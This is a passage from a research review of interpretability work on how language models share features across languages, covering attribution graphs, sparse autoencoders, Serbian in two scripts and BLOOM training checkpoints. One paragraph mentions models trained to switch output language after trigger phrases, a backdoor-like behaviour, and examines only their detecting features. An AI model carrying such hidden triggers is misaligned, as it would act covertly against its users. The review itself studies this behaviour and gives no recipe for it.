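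Haiku's circuit represents the antonym relation, but the researchers found no neuron in Llama that did so on all the prompts. The same method did find a neuron for state capitals. Llama may spread the antonym operation over many neurons or carry it out in its attention layers, as Anthropic suspected of Haiku. The researchers also found no single neuron that controlled the output language, but one neuron in the last layer accounted for an estimated 24 percent of the score of the leading answers on Hindi prompts.

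### Models trained on chosen mixtures of languages

Outside researchers can't vary the training mixture of Gemma or Llama, so they can't use these models to test how the mixture affects a circuit. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore trained nine small models.

| | GPT-2-style models | TinyStories models |
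|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Parameters | 177.6 million | 68.5 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Simple stories translated into five languages |
| Training tokens | 3.55 billion | 1.37 billion |
| Share of English | 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent; none in one further model | 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent |

The non-English data was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. When English made up 90 percent of the data, each of the other languages had only 2.5 percent, or about 89 million tokens for a GPT-2-style model. The researchers trained the tokenizer and the cross-layer transcoders on equal amounts of all five languages. This avoids the main bias of the public dictionaries, which were trained mostly on English.

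To measure how multilingual a feature is, they used a version of the entropy score that other researchers had used to find language-specific neurons:

$$M(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l$$

They split text into sequences of 16 tokens and counted a feature as active on a sequence if it fired on any token. $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. Dividing by ln 5 keeps the score between 0 (one language only) and 1 (all five equally). A feature split evenly between two languages scores ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43.

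A middling score may come from a bilingual feature or from a mostly French one that occasionally fires on other languages. For example, a feature with 80 percent of its active sequences in French and 5 percent in each other language scores 0.48, slightly more than a feature split evenly between two languages.

Harrasse and colleagues calculated each feature's score on the 100 sequences that activated it most strongly, then averaged the scores within each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often. In all four 12-layer models that included English, the average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The share of English made little difference to this pattern.

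The result agrees with Anthropic's claim that sharing peaks in the middle layers. However, it is a looser test than comparing translations, because punctuation features would score highly and the weighting favours frequent features. The low values in the first layers also depend partly on using the strongest activations. When the researchers used a general sample of text, the overall shape was similar but the early layers scored higher. Many features in those layers respond mainly to one token, and weakly to unrelated tokens in other languages.

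The team also trained a transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose and fell in this model too, except for a jump in the last layer. They suspect the jump is an artefact of training, since some features in that layer have tiny activations that hardly affect the reconstruction but greatly change the score.

The 4-layer models showed no peak, and all their layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size before the pattern appears. Depth could equally be the reason, because four layers leave little room for separate input, middle and output stages. The two groups of models were also trained on very different text.

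### A model trained without English

The most informative of the nine models was trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its score followed the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6 of 12. Evidently, a model can develop multilingual features in its middle layers without relying on English. The logit-lens results on BLOOM also suggested this, but BLOOM's training data included English.

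Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is a fundamental property of the architecture. That goes too far, because their 4-layer models lacked the peak and only one model was trained without English. They also call the shared space a "pivot language", which is confusing because they mean a space that belongs to no single language.

The experiment shows that sharing features across languages doesn't require English. It doesn't rule out an English pivot in models trained mostly on English, because English features that also processed Chinese would score as multilingual.

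On some prompts, attribution graphs for the model trained on 90 percent English data showed no group of English features in the late layers. This suggests that the model doesn't always use English as an intermediate step.

Whether the models used language-specific or multilingual features depended more on the type of word they had to predict than on the training mixture. They relied on language-specific features throughout when the next word was a preposition, as in *It was a piece* or *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"). They used multilingual features in the middle layers to complete *Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four* in any of the five languages. Schut and colleagues' logit-lens results showed a similar difference between content words and function words.

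Some sharing began as early as the first layer, which sometimes linked words with the same meaning in different languages when the tokenizer kept them whole. The researchers also found features that connect the Arabic word "qalb" (heart) with change or transformation, and infer that the model recovers deep etymological relations. A simpler explanation is that Arabic normally omits short vowels, so "heart" and the verb "to turn over" are written the same way.

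Llama 3.2 1B had the same three stages on more complex prompts. Harrasse and colleagues asked it to translate "flower" into French and Arabic, and to complete *The best dish is* in different languages, for which it named foods suited to each language. Early features were specific to the input language, middle features were language-neutral, and late features were specific to the output language.

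### Changing the output language

Harrasse and colleagues found that a few features near the output of these models fire on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in one language. They resemble the marker features that others had found in Gemma and Llama. The graphs trace their activation back to early-layer features and the input tokens, so information about the language appears to travel forward from the words of the prompt.

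Anthropic changed Haiku's output language by swapping features in the first few layers that responded to cues such as French quotation marks. Harrasse and colleagues saw similar early features on their own antonym prompt but not consistently on other prompts. The early position of Haiku's language features may therefore be partly due to the quotation marks in the prompt.

They also found that the dominant training language had fewer of these very frequent features than the other languages, both in their own models and in Llama. This supports Anthropic's claim that English is the default output language and needs less language-specific machinery.

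The researchers tested the features by setting those for one language to zero and inserting those for another, using activations from a translation of the prompt. The answer in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to make it the top prediction, they typically had to change more features or search for an intervention strength that worked. They give no success rate, so their conclusion that such interventions work "reliably" is stronger than the evidence.

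Another of their results, that 77 to 84 percent of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, is best set aside. By their definition, at least half of the sequences that activate a language-specific feature must be in that language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them. The true overlap should therefore be close to zero, and the published percentages must measure something else.

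The next table compares Haiku's three swaps with the closest experiments on features in open models.

| Swap in Haiku | Closest experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Hanna and colleagues suppressed Spanish features in Gemma 2 2B | English continuation on one prompt |
| Language | Harrasse and colleagues exchanged late language features in their own models | New language rose in the ranking, but usually needed further changes to come first |
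| Operand (small to hot) | Harrasse and colleagues strengthened features for men and women on an Arabic prompt | Correct answer, but the question stayed the same |
| Operation (antonym to synonym) | None reported in these studies | – |

Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California in Gemma, but only in English. Fierro and colleagues moved relations from English prompts into Spanish ones, which is comparable to changing the operation, but they copied whole vectors rather than features.

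A closer replication would take the features for heat from a Chinese prompt and insert them into a French one, so that none of them came from English.

### Why the models do worse in Arabic

Multilingual models don't answer equally well in every language, even if the languages share concepts. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues gave their models the prompt *The opposite of "men" is* in five languages.

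Two groups of features competed. One represented men and women together and led to "women", while the other copied "men" from the prompt. In the model with 90 percent English, the Arabic prompt didn't activate the first group, and the model answered wrongly. The Arabic prompt did activate that group in the model with 50 percent English. Results in languages other than English improved further at 20 percent English, especially for those in Latin script, but English still activated the group most strongly.

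When the researchers strengthened the first group and weakened the second, the failing prompts produced the right answer. In the model with 20 percent English, a prompt that lists sports and asks for the category failed only in Arabic. Strengthening a group of features for naming sports corrected the error.

These repairs are evidence that shared features can affect a model's output in Arabic, because the later layers turned them into the right Arabic word. However, the researchers searched multipliers from 1 to 30 in both directions to find ones that worked. The failures show that a model can have a shared feature that a prompt activates in one language but not in another.

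Harrasse and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the tokenizer splits Arabic words. For example, it splits the word for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar".

| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Agreement between token boundaries and units of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Tokens that carry no meaning by themselves | 89 percent | 58 percent |

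When the tokenizer splits words into several tokens, the model uses its first few layers to reassemble them, and the connections from the input tokens to the relevant features are weaker. Across five languages, the correlation between the amount of splitting and the strength of these connections was −0.82. With so few languages, it is hard to separate the effect of splitting from that of the script or the amount of training data.

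In their abstract, the researchers blame the splitting on a tokenizer biased towards English, but in their appendix they find that each language got a fair share of the vocabulary. There they attribute the splitting to the structure of Arabic words, an explanation that fits their numbers better.

They also trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features for the target language grew stronger. They take this as a sign that the model had mainly lacked good connections from shared concepts to words in that language. That is plausible, but training a model to predict German words would probably change the layers nearest the output most anyway. The extra training also helped the early layers assemble words in Arabic and German but had the opposite effect in Chinese.

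### The same parts with different signals

Transcoder graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't show whether languages also share attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Studies that trace whole components can show this. In a case study of English and Chinese, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit when both languages follow the same grammatical process.

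*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits for prompts in several languages in Gemma 2 2B and mGPT, another multilingual model. Most of the attention heads and MLP blocks involved are the same across languages. However, when the paper compares Gemma's circuits by the particular signals passing between components, using Jaccard distance, the prompts group by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits also correlates strongly with how much the languages differ in syntax and ancestry.

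Two languages can use the same attention head to pass partly different information. How much sharing researchers find depends on how finely they divide up the model, just as a larger dictionary lowers the overlap between features. A diagram of attention heads could therefore show almost complete sharing in a model whose features overlap much less.

### How much the graphs can confirm

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to the trace of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Similarly, a graph for "small" in French doesn't establish how a model handles antonyms in general. The study of 54 antonym prompts is stronger in this respect, because a neuron scored well only if it played the same role across many prompts.

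The graphs for open models have the same gap as Haiku's antonym circuit, because the transcoder and neuron methods both hold attention patterns fixed. Llama may therefore have a shared representation of the antonym operation that the neuron method can't detect.

Error nodes are another obstacle. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that many graphs contain too many of them for researchers to trace the important circuits. In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs, features rather than error nodes carried about 75 to 80 percent of the influence on the output. The remainder could include the parts of a language that the dictionary represents badly.

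Transcoders can also split a continuous arrangement of concepts into separate features. Other work suggests that language models represent numbers along a spiral and add them by rotating it, but attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of numbers, more like a lookup table. A transcoder could split a concept shared across languages in the same way, so the graphs may understate how much languages share.

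The results also depend on the researchers' choices. Hanna et al. and Harrasse et al. both grouped features by hand, based on the features' labels and the text that activates them most. A group called "men and women" may contain features that also do other things, and the entropy Harrasse et al. report for each group is an average over the features they chose for it. They checked the groups with interventions, but tuned the interventions' strength to get an effect.

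The models are also small. Hanna and colleagues' Spanish example comes from a model with about 2 billion parameters. In the 12-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, the table of token vectors takes up about half of the 177.6 million parameters. Such models are good for testing the effect of training data, but they can't show that a much larger model would organise its languages the same way.

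The replications differ in how independent they are. Hanna and Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer in an Anthropic fellowship programme, where Lindsey and Ameisen, who led the original Haiku papers, were their mentors and co-authors. Their Gemma result is therefore not an outside replication, though others can easily check it because the model, transcoders and code are public. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the method, but Goodfire used its version to study how GPT-2 compares years, not how models handle languages. Harrasse and colleagues drew their graphs with circuit-tracer but trained their own models and transcoders. The antonym study on Llama is the most independent test of Haiku's circuit, since a separate group did it without transcoders. It found the shared concepts and the late language-specific stage, but not the shared operation.

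## Whether the shared fraction grows with model size

Anthropic's evidence that sharing grows with scale comes from two models that also differed in their training and their dictionaries. Results from families of open models are mixed so far. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models represent a Serbian sentence more similarly when it is written in Cyrillic and in Latin script. In Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model shares about as many features between languages as the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Studies of BLOOM at different points in its training show that sharing also changes with the amount of text a model has learned from, which complicates comparisons by size.

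### Serbian in two alphabets

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It is smaller than Karne's study of feature labels, with 30 sets of three short English sentences. Each set contains an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Serbian versions, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them. As in the other study, each Serbian sentence appears in both alphabets, and Gemma's tokenizer splits the two versions into different tokens.

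Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each sentence, in three or four layers per model, counting a feature as active if its activation was above 0.1. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries had 65,536 features at every model size. The table gives the Jaccard overlap for Serbian, averaged over the layers and over the two scripts or directions.

| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
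|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrases, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrases, different scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, different scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Overlap between the two versions of a sentence rose with each increase in model size, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell by half. Karne concludes that larger models represent meaning more independently of script.

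The flat overlap between paraphrases in different scripts seems to contradict this. Karne suggests that larger models get better at recognising the same content in both scripts but also become more sensitive to the exact wording, and that these two effects cancel out. The figures for paraphrases in the same script support this explanation, since their overlap fell from 0.61 at 270M to 0.50 at 27B. Switching scripts as well as wording lowered the overlap further, to 0.49 at 270M but only to 0.47 at 27B.

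A ratio can correct for both the falling baseline and the falling ceiling:

$$R = \frac{J_{\text{paraphrase, different scripts}} - J_{\text{unrelated, different scripts}}}{J_{\text{paraphrase, same script}} - J_{\text{unrelated, same script}}}$$

$R$ is 0 if changing the script removes all the similarity that comes from meaning, and 1 if it removes none. Karne's figures give 0.56, 0.78, 0.82, 0.88 and 0.89 for the five models, from smallest to largest. Sharing between scripts grows with size on this measure, but about two thirds of the increase comes between the two smallest models.

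Karne also reports that changing the script alters the active features less than paraphrasing does, both on average and in the three largest models. In the smallest model, changing the script altered them more than paraphrasing did.

A bigger limitation is that the whole series covers only Serbian. None of Karne's 14 comparisons pairs a Serbian sentence with its English translation, although the dataset contains both. A model that processed Serbian and English with entirely separate mechanisms could produce the same table.

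### More sharing or better Serbian

The English sentences in the same study suggest another explanation for the trend. In English, the overlap between paraphrases exceeded the overlap between unrelated sentences by 0.28 in both the smallest and the largest model, with little change in between. In Serbian, this margin was only 0.13 in the smallest model and 0.29 in the largest.

By this measure, the smallest model separates meanings about as well as the largest one in English, but much less well in Serbian. In the smallest model, two unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script had an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.35 for two unrelated English sentences. Perhaps much of its representation of any Serbian sentence reflects only that the text is Serbian.

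Much of the growth in the table may therefore come from larger models learning more Serbian. That would still be an effect of scale, but not a change in how a model organises languages it already knows. Repeating the measurements for English and French, which even small models handle fairly well, would help to separate the two effects.

### Converting between measures of overlap

Other researchers report the shared fraction $f$, which is the share of each text's active features that are also active in the other text. The formula that converted Haiku's Jaccard overlap into such a share also works in reverse:

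$$J = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

A shared fraction of 50 percent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. Karne's increase in Jaccard overlap from 0.50 to 0.65 corresponds to an increase in the shared fraction from 67 to 79 percent.

The formula is exact for a single pair of texts that activate the same number of features. A top-k SAE normally ensures this, but the JumpReLU SAEs that Karne used do not. When researchers report only an average shared fraction, applying the formula to that average slightly understates the average Jaccard overlap, because the curve gets steeper as $f$ rises.

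### Maths problems in six languages

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bogdanov and Huang, compares five small models from four families. Each model attempted 250 school maths problems separately in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left from 60 problems for Llama to 202 for the larger Qwen model.

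They trained their own top-k SAEs on the models' solutions. Each SAE has four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 128 features active per token. They then compared solutions to the same problem in different languages. The last column of the table shows their shared fractions, converted with the formula above.

| Model | Layers | Shared fraction | Approximate Jaccard overlap |
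|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15–30 | 87–96% | 0.77–0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16–26 | 11–62% | 0.06–0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21–34 | 13–51% | 0.07–0.34 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1–20 | 1–17% | 0.01–0.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11–27 | 4–6% | 0.02–0.03 |

Four of these models have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, yet their shared fractions range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If these numbers are right, the shared fraction depends far less on size than on model family.

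More than doubling the number of parameters didn't increase the shared fraction in the two Qwen models, the only pair from one family, though this range of sizes is small compared with Karne's. In both models, the fraction rose with depth, from 11–15 percent in the earliest layers tested to 50–62 percent in the last. Three quarters of the way through the layers, it was 19 percent in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger. Around 86 percent of the way through, it was 40 percent in both, and near the end it was higher in the smaller model.

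Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found more feature sharing in the larger of two Gaperon models, which are English–French models trained to switch to French or German after certain trigger phrases. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared no detecting features at any of 10 layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared some at 13 of 27 layers, with a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.37. These features respond to triggers rather than to ordinary concepts.

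The low figures for Llama and Phi may reflect how Bogdanov and Huang matched positions, rather than separate processing of each language. They counted back from the end of each solution, by up to 500 tokens. The token 200 places from the end may belong to the second step of a calculation in Chinese and the third in German, so the features may differ because the solutions are at different stages. Even so, Llama's 4–6 percent is several times the 1 percent expected from two random sets of 128 features.

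### Swapping the features that two languages share

Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether shared features are interchangeable, meaning that the model behaves the same when a feature takes the value it had in another language. For a French solution and a Chinese solution to the same problem, the test works as follows:

1. Encode the residual-stream vector from each solution with the SAE.
2. Find the features that are active in both.
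3. In the French encoding, replace the activations of those features with the Chinese ones and leave everything else alone.
4. Decode the result, add back the part of the French vector that the SAE had missed, and put it into the model.
5. Compare the model's prediction at the end of the reasoning with its normal prediction.

If three features have activations of 5, 2 and 0 in French and 3, 0 and 4 in Chinese, only the first is shared. The swap changes the French activations to 3, 2 and 0.

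The researchers measured the disruption with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the normal probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the swap. $D$ is zero if the prediction doesn't change. They divided it by the number of shared features, so that a model would not look worse just because the swap altered more of them.

To see whether greater similarity makes features more interchangeable, they trained a second SAE at every layer, with an extra objective that rewarded similar feature activations for the same problem in different languages. They then measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether the same examples lie close together in two sets of vectors, even if one set is rotated relative to the other.

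The second SAE raised CKA at nearly every layer of every model. It reduced the disruption per shared feature at all 25 layers in Qwen, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of the 16 in Gemma. In Llama, CKA rose by as much as 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1, without consistently reducing the disruption.

The two measures can disagree for several reasons. Overlap records only whether a feature is active in both languages, so a feature with an activation of 10 in French and 2 in Chinese counts as shared, even though swapping the values could change the output a lot. CKA describes how the examples are arranged, and later layers can respond differently to two sets of vectors with the same arrangement. The extra objective also changes only the dictionary and not the language model, so a more uniform description of the model need not match what its later layers use.

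The swap test is limited too, because it changes only the features that two languages share. It can't detect how much of the computation lies in features they don't share, so a model with very little sharing could pass it easily.

### Gemma's 90 percent

The study's controls suggest that most of Gemma's shared features don't respond to the content of the problems. If they did, Gemma's very high shared fraction would be the best evidence in any open model for a common concept space.

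In one control, Bogdanov and Huang took the new activations from a different maths problem. If shared features carry the content of a problem, this should disrupt the output more than using the same problem in another language. It did for the ordinary SAEs in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. At Gemma's layer 21, the disruption per feature was 0.0081 with a different problem and 0.0088 with the same one. The researchers attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90 percent of its features "regardless of problem".

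In another control, they shuffled the activations among the shared features. This was about seven times as disruptive in Gemma as the normal swap. So each shared feature seems to have a typical strength that the model depends on but that varies little between problems. One would expect this of features that are active on almost any text.

A mismatch in scaling could explain why so many features are always active. The researchers trained the SAEs on normalised activations, from which they had subtracted the mean $\mu$, dividing the result by the standard deviation. For the swaps, they encoded the original activations without normalising them. Leaving aside the division, the encoder's scores for an original vector $x$ are

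$$Wx + b = (W\mu + b) + W(x - \mu)$$

The first part of a feature's score is the same for every text. If it is much larger than the second part, which varies with the text, it alone determines which 128 features score highest. Suppose the first part is 90, 70 and 20 for three features, and the second part changes each score by at most 5. The first two features will then outrank the third on every text, in every language.

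Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swaps with normalised activations at a few layers. The second SAE's advantage remained in Qwen but reversed at three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The number of shared features also changed, so even Qwen's shared fractions depend partly on whether activations are normalised. In Gemma, the check produced no valid swaps. The procedure skips pairs of texts with no active features in common, so a lack of shared features could explain this, but so could a technical fault.

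Karne's study includes the same Gemma model with different dictionaries. In that study, two unrelated English sentences had a Jaccard overlap of 0.22, and an English sentence and an unrelated Serbian one had an overlap of about 0.17. A shared fraction of 90 percent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82. The 90 percent therefore seems more likely to reflect the SAEs and how the researchers applied them than Gemma's use of nearly all the same features in every language.

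### How sharing develops during training

Larger models often train on more text, so comparing models of different sizes can't always separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of training. Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, helps because the architecture and number of parameters stay the same.

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used checkpoints of BLOOM with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and used machine translation on sentences with and without each concept. They scored each MLP neuron on how well its activation separated the two kinds of sentence. For each concept, they compared each language's 500 highest-scoring neurons.

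In the smaller model, languages shared few neurons early in training. The overlap rose until about step 100,000 and then levelled off. By then, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept (a Jaccard overlap of 0.09), far more than the two or three expected by chance if each set were drawn at random from the model's roughly 100,000 MLP neurons. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The larger model developed in the same way, but the study compares the models' trends over training rather than their levels of sharing.

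The researchers also activated the neurons for a concept without giving the model any text to continue. At step 10,000, neurons found with Spanish sentences about earthquakes made the model write about earthquakes in Spanish. At step 400,000, the same procedure usually produced English text about earthquakes. This is causal evidence that the neurons had become less tied to Spanish, and it fits the idea of English as a default. However, neurons found with Swahili sentences did not produce a notable amount of Swahili at any checkpoint.

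Riemenschneider and Frank attribute these changes to compression. A model has limited room, so it merges "house", "casa" and "Haus" once it can no longer store them separately. If that is the main reason models share concepts, a larger model should share less than a smaller one trained on the same text, because it has more room for separate copies. Anthropic reported the opposite, that the larger model shares more. Riemenschneider and Frank cite a 2020 finding by Dufter and Schütze that too many parameters may harm a model's multilingual performance.

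Sharing could rise during training because of compression, or because a model has to learn what an earthquake is before it can represent the concept generally. The checkpoints don't show which is the cause, since both explanations predict more sharing as training goes on. But they predict opposite effects of model size. A larger model has more capacity, which would reduce the pressure to share, but it also usually learns concepts faster and better, which would increase sharing.

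Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed features instead of neurons in a 1-billion-parameter BLOOM model. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would have different lists of features, so the researchers used a crosscoder, which learns one list for several checkpoints together. If $x_c$ is the vector from checkpoint $c$, then

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{enc}^{c}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{dec}^{c}\,f + b^{c}$$

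Every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, but they all use the same features $f$.

The researchers tested the middle layer on pairs of sentences in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. For each language, the researchers used gradient-based estimates to find the ten features that contributed most to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then counted how many of the ten any two languages shared.

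Overlap was moderate after 6 billion tokens of training, slightly lower among the four European languages after 55 billion, and much higher after 341 billion. The model was about as accurate at 55 billion tokens as at 341 billion, so sharing can increase without an increase in model size or task accuracy. With only ten features per language, though, a change in one or two visibly changes the overlap.

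Some features became less tied to one language as training went on. At 6 billion tokens, an important feature for main verbs worked only in English. Later, the model had a single feature for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que", and another for words meaning "boss" in five languages, including Hindi. But even at the end of training, Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this may be because the two languages have more complex agreement rules or make up less of the training data.

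The two BLOOM studies differ on when sharing stops growing. In one, the neurons for concepts had mostly settled by step 100,000, while in the other, grammatical features continued to converge late in training. Both findings may be right, since the studies measured different things in models of different sizes. Either way, any comparison between sizes has to account for the amount of training.

### What else changes with size

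The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 2 trillion training tokens for the 1B model, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B. In most of Karne's series, the larger models were therefore also trained on much more text. The 12B and 27B models isolate size best, since the 27B was trained on only 17 percent more text. Between them, the overlap for identical sentences rose from 0.62 to 0.65, and $R$ rose from 0.88 to 0.89. The effect of size looks small, although $R$ was already close to its maximum.

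Two other details of Gemma's training may affect the fraction of features it shares across languages. The training text included parallel data (texts with their translations), which could encourage a model to represent languages alike. The models also learned from the predictions of a teacher model, and a small model trained this way may develop differently from one that learns from text alone. The trend in Gemma may therefore not apply to other model families.

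Dictionaries are just as hard to match. McDougall and colleagues offer the same dictionary sizes and sparsity targets for every Gemma 3 model, but the residual stream is much wider in the larger models. A dictionary of 65,536 features therefore has about 100 features per dimension in the 270M model and only 12 in the 27B one. *Qwen-Scope* gives its non-mixture models 16 features per dimension, or about 32,000 for Qwen3 1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3 8B. Both choices can bias comparisons across model sizes. A fixed number may leave out more of what a large model represents, while a growing number may split its features more finely and lower the overlap.

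The shared fraction can depend heavily on which SAE is used to measure it. At layer 20 of Qwen3 1.7B, Bogdanov and Huang found a shared fraction of 18 percent with an ordinary SAE and 45 percent with a second SAE trained to make languages look alike. This difference within one model is larger than most differences one might hope to find between model sizes.

Active features can also change when the language doesn't. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied features that become inactive when the input changes but its meaning stays consistent, in GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and all five sizes of Gemma 3. In Gemma, many of these features were only weakly related to the model's current vector at the noun in each input, not opposed to it. This is another reason to use paraphrases in one language as a baseline. Without one, a larger model that distinguishes wording more finely would seem to share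 fewer of its features across languages.

Depth also complicates comparisons between model sizes. Layer 12 is two thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 3 model but a fifth of the way through the largest. If sharing peaks in the middle, comparing layers with the same number would give a false trend. Gemma Scope 2 partly solves this by offering its widest choice of dictionaries at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of each model's depth. Matching relative depth may still fail if large models finish converting tokens into concepts at a smaller fraction of their depth. Depth may also explain why the 4-layer models that Harrasse and colleagues trained had no peak in sharing in their middle layers.

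Larger models are usually better at more languages, which confounds comparisons across model sizes. Bogdanov and Huang reduced this confound by testing each model only on problems it solved in every language. As a result, weaker models were tested on fewer and probably easier problems than stronger ones.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would train several sizes of one architecture on the same text, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Researchers would compare checkpoints saved after equal amounts of text, and could then compare checkpoints that predict each language equally well. If the larger model shares a larger fraction of its features across languages in the first comparison but not the second, the probable reason is that it has learned the languages better.

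To build the dictionaries, researchers could train a single crosscoder on all the model sizes together, so that every size has the same list of features. McDougall and colleagues mention that crosscoders can combine activations from different models, and *Crosscoding Through Time* already does this for checkpoints. Since a crosscoder computes one set of activations for all its sources, they would have to measure each feature's effect in each model separately, as Bayazit and colleagues did. They could also train ordinary SAEs on balanced text, at both a fixed number of features and a fixed number per dimension, and check that the reconstructions are equally good for every model and language. A trend that appeared with only one kind of dictionary would be weak evidence. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the overlap varies by chance.

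The texts should include translations between languages with different scripts, along with paraphrases and unrelated texts in the same format. The ratio $R$ would work for languages as it does for scripts, with translations replacing paraphrases in the other script. Researchers would calculate $R$ at many relative depths and compare the whole curves, including their peaks, instead of averaging three or four layers.

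The swap tests show that measuring overlap is not enough. At each model size, researchers would also need to swap features between translations at their normal strengths and compare the effect with swaps from a different text. Anthropic's claim predicts that larger models will have a higher $R$ and that swaps between translations will disrupt them less. Compression predicts the opposite for models trained on the same text, so this experiment could distinguish between the two explanations.
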